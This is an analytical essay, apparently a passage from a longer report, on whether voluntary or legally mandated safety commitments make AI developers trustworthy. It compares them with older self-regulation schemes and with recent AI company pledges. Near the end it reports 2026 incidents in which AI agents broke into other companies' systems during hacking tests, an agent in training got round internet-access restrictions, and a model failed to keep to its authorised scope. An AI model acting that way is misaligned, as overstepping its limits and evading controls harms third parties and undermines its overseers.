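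A government mark doesn't necessarily mean that an outsider inspected the product. Many products sold in the EU must carry the CE mark, and for many of them the manufacturer does the assessment and applies the mark itself. Scharowski and colleagues note that some products carry the mark without meeting EU standards, and that this has led to additional quality labels, which confuse consumers further.

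### Who should write the rules

Larger surveys have asked people about policy instead of products. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages of randomly varied features, to estimate how much each feature matters.

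Each participant saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to strengthen innovation. Either government authorities or technology firms would develop it, and it would apply either nationally or internationally. Participants picked one proposal from each pair and rated both.

Safety mattered most. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. The preference for government authorities over technology firms was only about a quarter as large, or roughly 3 points. Both figures understate how people chose when the proposals actually differed on the feature in question. In about 43% of pairs, the two proposals had the same aim, so the aim couldn't affect the choice, and the same was true of who would develop the rules.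 The gap in the remaining 57% is therefore

gap when the proposals differ = overall gap / share of pairs that differ

This gives margins of about 21 points for safety (12 / 0.57) and 5 for government (3 / 0.57), so people chose safety over innovation by about 60% to 40% and government over firms by about 53% to 47%.

This small preference varied by country. People in China, Germany, the UK and the US preferred government authorities, those in India and South Africa had no significant preference, and Brazilians slightly preferred technology firms. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people turn to private organisations where the state is less well equipped to govern complex technology. Yoganathan and colleagues similarly found that the preference for government rules is stronger where regulation is of high quality.

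Preferences also depended on how AI was used, with people preferring government rules for policing and warfare. Police forces and armies belong to the state, so it would be strange to let technology firms write the rules for them. People had no clear preference about who should write the rules for AI in the workplace, which is the closest of the three to an ordinary commercial purchase. The survey didn't ask about general chatbots or frontier models.

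Participants read about who would develop a regulation, but not about whether companies could opt out, who would inspect them or what the penalties for a breach would be. The results therefore don't show whether people prefer mandated rules to voluntary ones. Rules that technology firms write could still be binding, as developers' own frameworks are under California's SB 53. A participant who chose "technology firms" might have had such an arrangement in mind, or might have imagined a company policy that no one could enforce.

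Support for regulation in general was strong in all seven countries, and even the less popular kinds of proposal scored above the middle of the rating scale. People who saw AI as risky supported regulation more, but trust in technology firms made no significant difference. Support for AI laws is therefore not a reliable measure of distrust in the companies, because people who trust a developer can still want a law.

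Lundgren and Tallberg argue that people are more likely to trust and comply with rules that match public preferences. They base this on earlier research in other fields, since their own survey didn't measure whether respondents would trust an AI product more under the rules those respondents chose. If the argument holds, their figures suggest that a government could gain more trust and compliance from rules that clearly put safety first than from taking the drafting away from companies.

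### Confidence in the regulator

A law can reassure customers only if they expect the government to apply it competently. *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), a Pew Research Center study, reports that a median of 55% of people across 25 countries trust their own country to regulate AI effectively, while 32% don't. The share who do was 89% in India, about two-thirds or more in Germany, the Netherlands, Australia, Indonesia, Israel and South Africa, and 22% in Greece.

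People can trust their government to regulate without preferring it to companies as the rule-maker. Indians had by far the most confidence in their country's regulation, yet in the experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg they had no significant preference for government authorities over technology firms, perhaps because they may trust both. Preference depends on how much people trust one rule-maker relative to the other, so people with little faith in their government could still prefer its rules if they trusted companies even less.

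The people who most want AI rules may be among the hardest to convince that the rules will work. According to Yoganathan and colleagues, people who are concerned about AI prefer government regulation more strongly. But in 19 of the countries Pew surveyed, people who were more concerned than excited about AI had less trust in their country to regulate it. In Greece, the difference was 35 percentage points. The two studies asked different people different questions, so connecting their findings is an inference. If it holds, it would help explain why a government can pass a popular AI law without making the public feel much safer.

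In most of the countries, supporters of the governing party had more trust in their country's ability to regulate AI. An election could therefore change how much a law reassures customers, even if the law, its enforcement and the companies' conduct stay the same. A voluntary label from an independent body might be less affected by elections, though no study here has followed people's trust over time.

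### From stated intentions to use

The chatbot experiment is closest to real use, because participants used a working product before deciding about their data. In the other studies, people rated fictional systems or policies. Scharowski and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people behave in such scenarios much as they do in real life. But survey participants see the label alone on a screen, with an explanation. Customers comparing real products also see the price, the features and what colleagues use, and may never look for a label. The effect on purchases is therefore probably smaller than the effect on stated intentions.

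Use can also rise or fall without any change in trust. An employee uses whichever assistant the company has bought. A person who thinks a chatbot's maker is careless with data may keep using the chatbot because it is free and better than the alternatives. People may also trust a certified diagnostic tool but never need one. A company could measure how a compliance notice affects use by showing it to a random half of its visitors, then comparing how many in each half sign up and what they agree to share. To test whether it matters that the rules are mandated, the company would need to compare that notice with an equally detailed one about its own voluntary policy.

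### Business buyers

The studies above asked consumers and members of the public, so they don't show how companies choose suppliers. A business buyer has more options than a private customer. It can ask for test results, have its lawyers read the developer's policies, and refuse to sign a contract until the developer accepts certain duties. It may also care more about who pays if something goes wrong than about whether a commitment inspires confidence.

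A customer's contract can make a voluntary standard binding on a developer without legislation, which blurs the distinction between voluntary and mandated commitments. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, is an international standard for how organisations manage their AI systems, and companies can have an outside body certify that they meet it. No general law requires this. But if a large customer makes certification a condition of the contract, the developer must obtain it or lose the sale, and may owe damages or lose the contract if it lets the certificate lapse.

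Requiring suppliers to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate might raise a buyer's trust, or it might replace trust, as the large deposits did in the laboratory. A purchasing department may demand the certificate mainly to defend its choice later. The standard covers an organisation's management processes, so a certified developer can still release a model that performs badly or behaves dangerously. If nearly every supplier obtains the certificate to stay eligible, buyers can no longer use it to tell careful suppliers from careless ones.

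Tender records could show how much certification matters to these buyers. A researcher could compare how often developers won contracts before and after certification, separating tenders that required a certificate from those that didn't. An increase in wins where the certificate was optional would be better evidence that buyers trusted certified suppliers more, since an increase where it was compulsory might mean only that the developer had become eligible. The researcher would also need to check that the developer hadn't improved its product or cut its price at the same time.

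## What happened when older industries regulated themselves

Economists have tried to judge whether voluntary schemes in older industries deserved trust by comparing the records of firms that joined with those of firms that stayed out. The main difficulty is that firms choose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members before the scheme began.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

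In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, and that most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. Accidents at careless companies therefore hurt careful ones too. In 1989 the main US trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety codes that every member had to adopt.

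Jennifer Nash, who studied voluntary industry codes, observes that they have emerged in industries that citizens and governments already distrusted. A researcher who compared industries might therefore find that those with codes were trusted less, even if the codes had raised trust.

Members had a lot of freedom in how they followed the codes, which listed over 100 management practices but didn't specify how much pollution to cut. According to King and Lenox, a company could meet the requirement for an "ongoing reduction of wastes" by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done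 so.

### Pollution at members' plants

King and Lenox studied 3,606 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996, about a third of which belonged to members. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a public record of the emissions that US law requires factories to report. They weighted each chemical by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated normal emissions for a facility of a given size and sub-industry, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

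In 1990, companies were more likely to be members if they polluted more than expected, were large or well known, or mainly made chemicals. A dirty company could get advice on cutting pollution, and after an accident it could point to its membership as evidence that it had followed accepted practice. Large and well-known companies had a different reason to join, since the industry's bad reputation hurt them most. King and Lenox found no sign that dirtier companies rushed to join later or that cleaner ones left.

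Members improved more slowly than non-members of similar size, visibility and past emissions. In a second test, which compared companies before and after they joined or left, membership made no statistically significant difference. Few companies had joined or left, so this test could easily have missed a real effect.

The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions nevertheless fell by almost half over the decade. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members kept improving at roughly their old pace. The fall in total emissions is therefore poor evidence that the programme changed its members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme might even have improved non-members more, by drawing attention to them.

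The study's main weakness is that members may have differed from non-members in ways the data don't capture. For example, they may have reported their emissions more fully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this problem with a sample of 3,278 plants over a longer period, 1988 to 2001. They looked for circumstances that would make a company more likely to join but wouldn't directly affect pollution at the plant they were studying. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, membership becomes cheaper for the whole company, but a Dow plant in Louisiana has no new reason to pollute less. If plants like the one in Louisiana pollute more than similar plants whose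 owners had less reason to join, membership is a likely cause.

They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution at the average plant was falling by 4% a year, so an increase of that size would cancel three to four years of progress. The exact size is uncertain. The earlier draft, which used fewer plants and measured pollution per employee, found no average reduction and increases of 7–9% in some estimates.

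The method also fails if pressure in New Jersey leads a company to move its dirtiest production to Louisiana. Pollution there would rise, and the method would wrongly attribute the increase to the programme. A second set of estimates uses facts such as whether a company belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed, rather than data on its other plants. But a company that joined a trade association in the 1980s may have differed in other ways that affected its later pollution.

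The programme seems to have done better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, applied a similar method to 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership reduced accidents. This may be because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and makes the news, whereas routine pollution mostly harms neighbours, who may not know about it. If so, a voluntary code works best where the company already has a strong reason to be careful. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cite studies of other voluntary pollution programmes, some of which found them quite effective and others useless or harmful.

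### Adding outside certification

Responsible Care later became stricter. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a defender of the programme responded to critics by saying that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and members now had a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. In 2005 the programme began requiring independent certification of every participant, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, a study of accidents at chemical facilities.

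Companies could still avoid the programme by staying out of the trade association, and no law punished members for breaking the codes. The reform therefore mainly added checking, so it is closer to a test of checking alone than most new laws are. But the new management system and security programme were introduced within a few years of the reform, so a change in members' conduct could have more than one cause.

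Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's estimates end in 2001, and their warning concerns programmes without independent certification. Their results don't show that certification would have solved the problem. King, who co-wrote the 2000 study, argues in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes combine impartial checks with pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, which suggests that audits alone achieve little.

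### How a privacy seal attracted the wrong websites

TRUSTe awarded privacy seals to websites, which paid it a yearly fee. Its founders included reputable companies that preferred private certification to the regulation the FTC was threatening. In 1999 the FTC endorsed such seals as an alternative to comprehensive rules on online privacy.

In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) tested whether the seal identified trustworthy sites. He used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites and entered a fresh email address in each online form to count the messages that arrived. The software also installed each program it found on a virtual computer to look for spyware. The table covers about half a million of the most popular sites.

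| Sites | Passed | Failed | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |

A seal should raise a visitor's trust only if

share of trustworthy sites with the seal > share of untrustworthy sites with the seal

Sites with the TRUSTe seal, however, were less likely to be trustworthy than sites without it. The seal appeared on about 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites and 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew these figures and saw the seal would have lowered their estimate of the chance that the site was trustworthy from 97.5% to 94.6%.

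Edelman's historical data suggest how this came about. TRUSTe listed 28 certified sites in January 1998, and none of them failed the later tests. Because these early members were reputable, visitors had grounds to trust the seal, which made it valuable to sites that visitors might otherwise have avoided. Such sites could get it easily because TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of their own practices, and some of its requirements repeated what the law or the credit card networks already demanded. TRUSTe also earned a fee only when it certified a site. By January 2000, 1.8% of the 1,467 sites on its list were untrustworthy, and by January 2006, 3.4% of 1,554 were. These figures are lower than the 5.4% in the table because they cover the whole list, not only the popular sites.

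Microsoft and eBay still displayed the TRUSTe seal when Edelman wrote, unlike the good sellers in Akerlof's used-car market, who leave. Edelman suggests that some visitors were naive, or judged the seal by the sites that had it in earlier years. If so, a seal can remain profitable long after it stops being informative, and the respectable companies that keep it help make the other companies displaying it look safe.

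TRUSTe disputed the findings in *TRUSTe Certifications and Online Trust* (2006), saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that all the others had to change something before being certified. It added that one of four sites Edelman had criticised by name had never been certified and was on the list by mistake, and that two others had left the programme. Its strongest objection was that SiteAdvisor wasn't an authority on privacy. A site could flood its users with email and still follow its privacy policy, so some sites may have failed Edelman's test while keeping their promise to TRUSTe.

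Edelman replies in effect that visitors take a seal as a general sign of good conduct without reading the small print. The Swiss interviews about AI labels support him, since interviewees misunderstood what "fair user interaction" covered. He also discloses that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. The comparison held up in several checks, including one limited to sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail. His historical figures are weaker, because he judged each site's earlier conduct by its later behaviour.

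BBBOnLine examined applicants more closely and required them to have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. The sites it certified did slightly better than average, but only three of them failed, so the difference could be chance. It had issued just 631 certificates and had a backlog of applicants, and it later stopped accepting new applicants for its privacy seal. The strict checks may have kept the seal meaningful but made it too rare to help most visitors.

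In 2014 the FTC alleged that between 2006 and January 2013 TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly rechecks it advertised. TRUSTe settled and paid $200,000, less than $200 for each missed check. The law had not required TRUSTe to offer yearly rechecks, but it did forbid deceiving customers about them. The penalty came years after the first alleged failures, and in the meantime visitors had no easy way to discover them.

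### What an ISO 14001 certificate separates

ISO 14001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its effects on the environment. A factory must set environmental goals, assign responsibility for them, commit to obeying the law and correct problems it finds. Companies adopt the standard voluntarily, and an outside auditor can certify that they follow it. Responsible Care had no such outside check in its first decade. But ISO 14001 doesn't limit emissions, so a certified factory can pollute more than an uncertified one.

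The evidence on conduct is more favourable than for early Responsible Care. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), compared certified and uncertified facilities in the United States and found that certified ones complied better with clean-air law. They tried to correct for well-run factories possibly being more likely to seek a certificate. As with Responsible Care, the correction works only if whatever prompts a factory to certify doesn't also affect its compliance directly. US regulators already inspected these factories, so the result may not hold where an auditor is the only outsider who checks.

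Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Ann Terlaak found in *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions* (2005) that American facilities were more likely to seek certification when their buyers were far away or abroad. A buyer in the same town can visit the factory and hear about its problems, but a buyer overseas may have little information besides the certificate. A local regulator with its own inspection reports should also learn less from the certificate than a distant customer does. Certification of AI developers could likewise matter most to small customers who can't demand test results.

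### When India made social spending compulsory

Firms could stay out of all these schemes, but India's government took the rare step of making a voluntary practice a duty. Since the financial year ending in March 2015, Section 135 of the Companies Act of 2013 has required firms above a certain size or profit to spend at least 2% of their average profit on social causes, such as education, health and the environment. A firm that spends less must explain why, and this requirement is stricter than the spending requirement itself.

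For *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* (2016), Dharmapala and Khanna collected spending figures for the years before and after the law took effect. They had complete figures for 55 of the 100 largest firms.

| Spending before the law | Firms | Share of profit, before | Share of profit, after | Total, before | Total, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | 45 | 0.8% | 1.5% | 14.1 billion rupees | 22.6 billion rupees |
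| 2% or more | 10 | 2.7% | 2.2% | 16.4 billion rupees | 13.0 billion rupees |

Total spending rose, but the ten firms that had given most generously cut back. Dharmapala and Khanna's 2018 journal version reports the same pattern. One of their explanations is that high spending had been a signal. Suppose that before the law, good firms spend 4% of their profit on social causes and the others spend nothing, so customers can tell them apart. The law raises the others to 2%, and good firms might now have to spend much more, perhaps 8%, to stand out as clearly. If that costs more than the reputation is worth, they cut back to 2% and customers can no longer distinguish them from the others.

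If this happened, some of the earlier generosity was partly an attempt to stand out from other firms. A mandated rule would then raise the lowest standards but remove a reason for firms to exceed the minimum.

Other explanations fit the same figures. Firms may have taken 2% as the officially correct amount, much as trustees in the laboratory gave back exactly the required minimum. Managers who had given out of conviction may have lost interest once the state demanded it. Firms may also have changed what they counted, because the official rules exclude spending in the normal course of business. A firm that had included such costs in its earlier figure would then report lower giving even if its spending had not changed.

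The ten firms might also have had an unusually generous year before the law and returned to normal afterwards. Dharmapala and Khanna doubt this, because firms that had spent between 1% and 2%, already above the median, increased their spending instead of falling back. Many firms also ended up at almost exactly 2%, which chance wouldn't explain. But the first test left out the ten high spenders, so some of them may still have had an exceptional year.

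The data cover only ten firms and include no comparison group of large firms exempt from the law, so they can't show which of these explanations is right. Nobody measured whether customers had ever noticed the extra spending or stopped rewarding it. If firms cut back because the spending had lost its value as a signal, the cuts should have been largest at firms that depend most on their public reputation. If managers copied the official figure, firms that sell only to other businesses should have cut back just as much.

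The evidence that the law raised the lowest standards is stronger. In a wider sample of nearly 4,000 firms, the chance of reporting any social spending rose about 33 percentage points more for firms the law covered than for others. Some of that rise may reflect better reporting, since most firms didn't have to disclose such spending before.

### What carries over to AI developers

Outsiders can't easily see how careful an AI developer is, just as visitors couldn't see what a website did with their email addresses. Developers also write many of their own standards, and many of their commitments describe procedures rather than results, as the Responsible Care codes did. The records of Responsible Care and TRUSTe are therefore a reason to check who joins a scheme before treating membership as a sign of quality. They don't show that developers with frameworks are worse than those without, because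 nobody has made that comparison.

AI has far fewer leading companies than these industries. With about a dozen published frameworks instead of thousands of chemical plants, researchers can't repeat these statistical comparisons with any precision. Having few companies might make self-regulation easier, because they can watch each other. King and Lenox cite the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, run by American nuclear plant operators, which another scholar credits with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. It twice gave the government regulator its own assessments of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. But regulation limited economic competition among those operators, whereas AI developers compete intensely, and few have a regulator that could shut down a system because a rival complained.

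AI also changes faster than chemistry. King and Lenox could follow the same 246 chemicals for ten years, but a safety test that was hard for one generation of models may be trivial for the next. So a developer's scores could improve because it became more careful or because the test became too easy.

The lack of a record of harm is the hardest difference to overcome. Factories emit pollution every year, but many frontier frameworks concern disasters that may happen once or never, so a careless developer can keep a clean record for a long time. Researchers would have to study precautions instead, such as whether developers completed the tests they promised. For that they would need evidence that companies now keep private. The chemical studies were possible only because a law made every large plant report its emissions, whether or not its owner had joined Responsible Care. King and Lenox note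 that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries.

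## Whether AI developers have kept their own commitments

AI developers have no compulsory reporting like that of the chemical plants, so researchers who score them rely mostly on what the companies publish about themselves. This makes it hard to tell whether a company broke a promise or kept it without saying so.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect threats from its own staff. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 gave enough evidence that it had done what it promised. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on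 76%. Vague wording in the commitments caused much of the disagreement, which the whole team settled by discussion.

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 out of 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, scored lowest, at 13%. The average was 53%.

A company could miss a point without having broken a commitment, because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish evidence of what they had done. Some indicators were also much easier to satisfy than others, as these examples show.

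| Indicator | Companies with enough public evidence |
|---|---|
| Reports what its models can do | 16 of 16 |
| Reports uses for which its models are unsuitable | 15 of 16 |
| Shares non-public safety information with the government | 2 of 16 |
| Gives its trust and safety teams resources or authority | 2 of 16 |
| Has a programme to detect insider threats | 1 of 16 |
| Helps citizens understand the technology | 0 of 16 |

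Every company described what its models can do, which also helps to sell them. OpenAI had the highest score but did not earn the point for reporting its models' limitations.

Scores were lowest for the security of model weights, at 17% on average. Eleven companies got no points, and the best three (OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) got two points out of three. Companies have a good reason not to disclose their defences, since the details could help a thief. Silence about rewards for outsiders who report security flaws is harder to excuse, because people need to know about the rewards to claim them. Eight companies got no points for that commitment.

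How much a receiver should infer from silence depends on how often companies publish a good practice when they have one. Suppose half of companies have the practice, and a share p of those publish it. The chance that a silent company has it is

0.5 × (1 − p) / (0.5 × (1 − p) + 0.5)

If p is 90%, as might be true of rewards for reporting flaws, the chance is about 9%. If p is 20%, as might be true of security measures, the chance is 44%, only slightly below the 50% a receiver would have assumed at the start.

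Some scores are too generous. Companies averaged 92% for watermarking and other ways of identifying AI-generated sound and images, partly because companies without models that generate sound or images got full marks. This can add 4 points out of 30, or 13 percentage points, to a company's total. Wang and colleagues also gave companies credit for helpful steps even when their other actions undermined those steps. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

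The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the companies that best kept their promises to the White House were already doing much of what they had promised. The commitments also suited some businesses better than others, since a company that barely develops models has few weights to protect. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report, six months after making a commitment, what they did because of it.

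### How much the companies promised

A company can keep every promise and still be careless if it promised little, so it also matters how much companies' own frameworks commit them to. On this measure, Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere, a Canadian developer, lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. Anthropic's 34% doesn't conflict with its 80% from Wang and colleagues, which measured evidence that it had acted on the White House commitments.

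Stelling and colleagues tested whether scores were low simply because criteria from older industries demand too much of a new one. They combined the best score that any company achieved on each criterion and found that a company adopting all these practices would score 54%, three times the median. Companies therefore leave out much that at least one competitor has already promised, which makes it harder for them to argue that such promises are impractical.

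The gap is widest for governance, meaning who makes safety decisions and who can challenge them. A company that copied the best practices would score 75% on governance, while the median score is 20%. Most companies scored zero on having an executive in charge of risk, and seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. These omissions matter most just before a launch. If nobody at a company has the job of objecting, keeping a promise to delay depends on the people who most want to release the model.

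Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear explanation. Several companies also judge the risk from their models relative to what competitors have released. A company with such a rule can lower its standards whenever a rival does without breaking its commitments.

### Reviews of compliance

A reviewer with access to internal records could answer the question that Wang and colleagues had to leave open. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) propose that an independent reviewer assess whether a company is following its own framework. They expect such reviews to improve compliance and reassure people inside and outside the company, but also to cost money, put confidential information at risk and damage the reputations of companies that do badly. They outline minimal, more ambitious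 and comprehensive versions, which differ, for example, in who does the review, what the reviewer sees and how much the public learns.

What a reviewer discloses, and to whom, affects trust as much as it affects the company's conduct. If the reviewer reports only to management, the company may improve, but its customers learn nothing. If the reviewer publishes a verdict without the evidence, customers have to trust the reviewer instead of the company.

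A review also measures a developer only against its own framework, so a clean review of a framework that scores 8% could be worth less than a critical review of one that scores 34%.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) comes close to what Homewood and colleagues propose. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the August 2026 report and other confidential data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

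METR published a second document the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to thezvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The uncertainty ranged from about 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the findings as showing that Anthropic had crossed its policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". With a range that wide, a company and its reviewer can honestly disagree about whether such a threshold has been crossed, but a careless company could also use the uncertainty as an excuse.

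Readers can't check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made checking harder. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable concern, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say that the redactions affected important evidence. McCandlish also promised a company report on where Anthropic stood against its policy. A reviewer can therefore dispute how Anthropic interprets its own threshold, but Anthropic still decides whether it has crossed that threshold.

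### A deadline and a share of computing power

Without a reviewer, outsiders can check only promises whose results are public. In May 2025, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* noted that xAI had missed its own deadline for a promised safety report. Writing such a report takes an AI company little effort, so meeting the deadline would have been only weak evidence that xAI was careful. Missing it was more informative, and anyone could check that xAI had done so.

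OpenAI pledged to devote at least 20% of its computing power to safety. Keeping the pledge would have been a strong signal, because computing power is among a developer's largest expenses, but only people inside the company could see how it was allocated. Jan Leike, a former safety researcher there, claimed that OpenAI had not kept the pledge. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*, chief executive Sam Altman responded in 2024 by reaffirming it. His response wasn't evidence that OpenAI had kept the pledge, so regulators and customers had to decide which of the two men to believe.

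Even an exact percentage leaves room for dispute. A company could count the computing power it uses to train a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests as safety work, though the same training makes the product easier to sell. An auditor would need to know what counts as safety work, over what period, and whether the 20% applies to the computers OpenAI had when it made the promise or to those it bought later.

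### Anthropic's promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports, including the August report that METR reviewed.

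Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops alone, its competitors will carry on, and those with the weakest safeguards will set the pace. In the race that Han and colleagues simulated, a careful developer earned nothing when its rival raced ahead, which gives this argument some support.

Critics reply that a promise to pause is useful because it binds a company when stopping is expensive. Suppose three developers adopt Anthropic's new condition, a "significant lead" means six months, and each developer is two months ahead of the next. None would have to stop, however dangerous their models were, because the leader is only two months ahead. The leader would have to consider stopping only once it was far ahead, when a delay would hurt it least. The condition also makes Anthropic's caution depend on what its rivals do.

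The new commitment is a weaker signal than the old one because keeping it requires a smaller sacrifice. But it may also be more honest. If Anthropic would have broken the original pledge once a rival caught up, customers and regulators who relied on it trusted the company too much, and the revision corrected their mistake. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have kept the original pledge, since they know of no occasion on which it required the company to stop.

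Anthropic's change to its pause commitment was public, but nobody outside the company could prevent it. The newsletter Transformer headlined its report *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), judging the whole idea by one company's revision. Other developers' pause commitments may well have lost credibility too, since Anthropic had the oldest and highest-scoring framework.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. Two months later METR reported that the company's own progress had sped up. Amodei had asked for coordination and had not promised that Anthropic would slow down alone, which is consistent with the revised policy. So regulators and customers can't assume from the company's support for a slower pace that it will slow down by itself.

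### OpenAI's pauses and its shelved model

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test of their hacking abilities. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI then paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had also got into other organisations' systems during tests, described similar steps in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), including a pause of several weeks in its riskier kinds of training.

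OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got round restrictions on its internet access. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), reported that the company would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), reported that the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

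Shelving a finished model is a costly signal, but it is unclear how much it cost OpenAI. The company had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, so its customers already had a new flagship model. Releasing a product that exceeds its instructions could also have led to lawsuits and lost contracts.

The decision is some evidence of care, because the test results were private and a careless company might have released the model without disclosing them. But OpenAI was under far more scrutiny than usual after a public incident, which would give even a careless company good reason to avoid another.

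Suppose receivers think there is a 50% chance that a developer is careful, and that a careful developer would shelve such a model 90% of the time. In a quiet year, a careless one might do so only 10% of the time. Seeing a model shelved would then raise the probability that the developer is careful to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90%

Under heavy public pressure, a careless developer might shelve the model 60% of the time, and the same decision would raise the probability only to

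0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%

The percentages are invented and matter less than the comparison. Anyone who wanted only to avoid a dangerous model that October had reason to be relieved, whatever OpenAI's motives were, but the delay was much weaker evidence of how OpenAI would behave once the public lost interest. Delaying a model that customers were waiting for, in a year with no recent incident, would be better evidence of care.

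The pauses were harder to check than the shelved release, because customers can see that a model hasn't appeared but not whether a company has stopped training one. OpenAI also judges for itself when its safeguards are good enough to resume. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California still sued the company in November over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents, though that complaint concerns what OpenAI did before it held back.

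### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

A different kind of commitment restricts what customers may do with a model. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. In late February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department declared the company a risk to its supply chain. Anthropic challenged that decision in court.

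The department could check whether Anthropic kept this commitment because, as the customer asking for fewer restrictions, it knew exactly what Anthropic would and wouldn't allow. Anthropic was punished for keeping the commitment and could have avoided that by giving in, so its refusal is stronger evidence that it would keep this promise under pressure than any published policy could be.

Some private customers seem to have approved. Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps soon after the dispute became public. This is weak evidence of trust, since people may have downloaded the app because it was in the news or to protest against the government. Approving of Anthropic's stand on surveillance also doesn't imply confidence in how it tests its models. But the episode shows that the same commitment can appeal to some audiences and alienate another, as the theory of signals with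 several audiences predicts.

The government's reaction is difficult to interpret because it was both a buyer and a regulator. The department objected, as a buyer, to a supplier that wanted a say in how it used the product. A government could refuse such terms even if it considered Anthropic careful and its models safe. By the end of September, Anthropic was one of six companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House, so the dispute hadn't stopped the government from accepting the company's promises.

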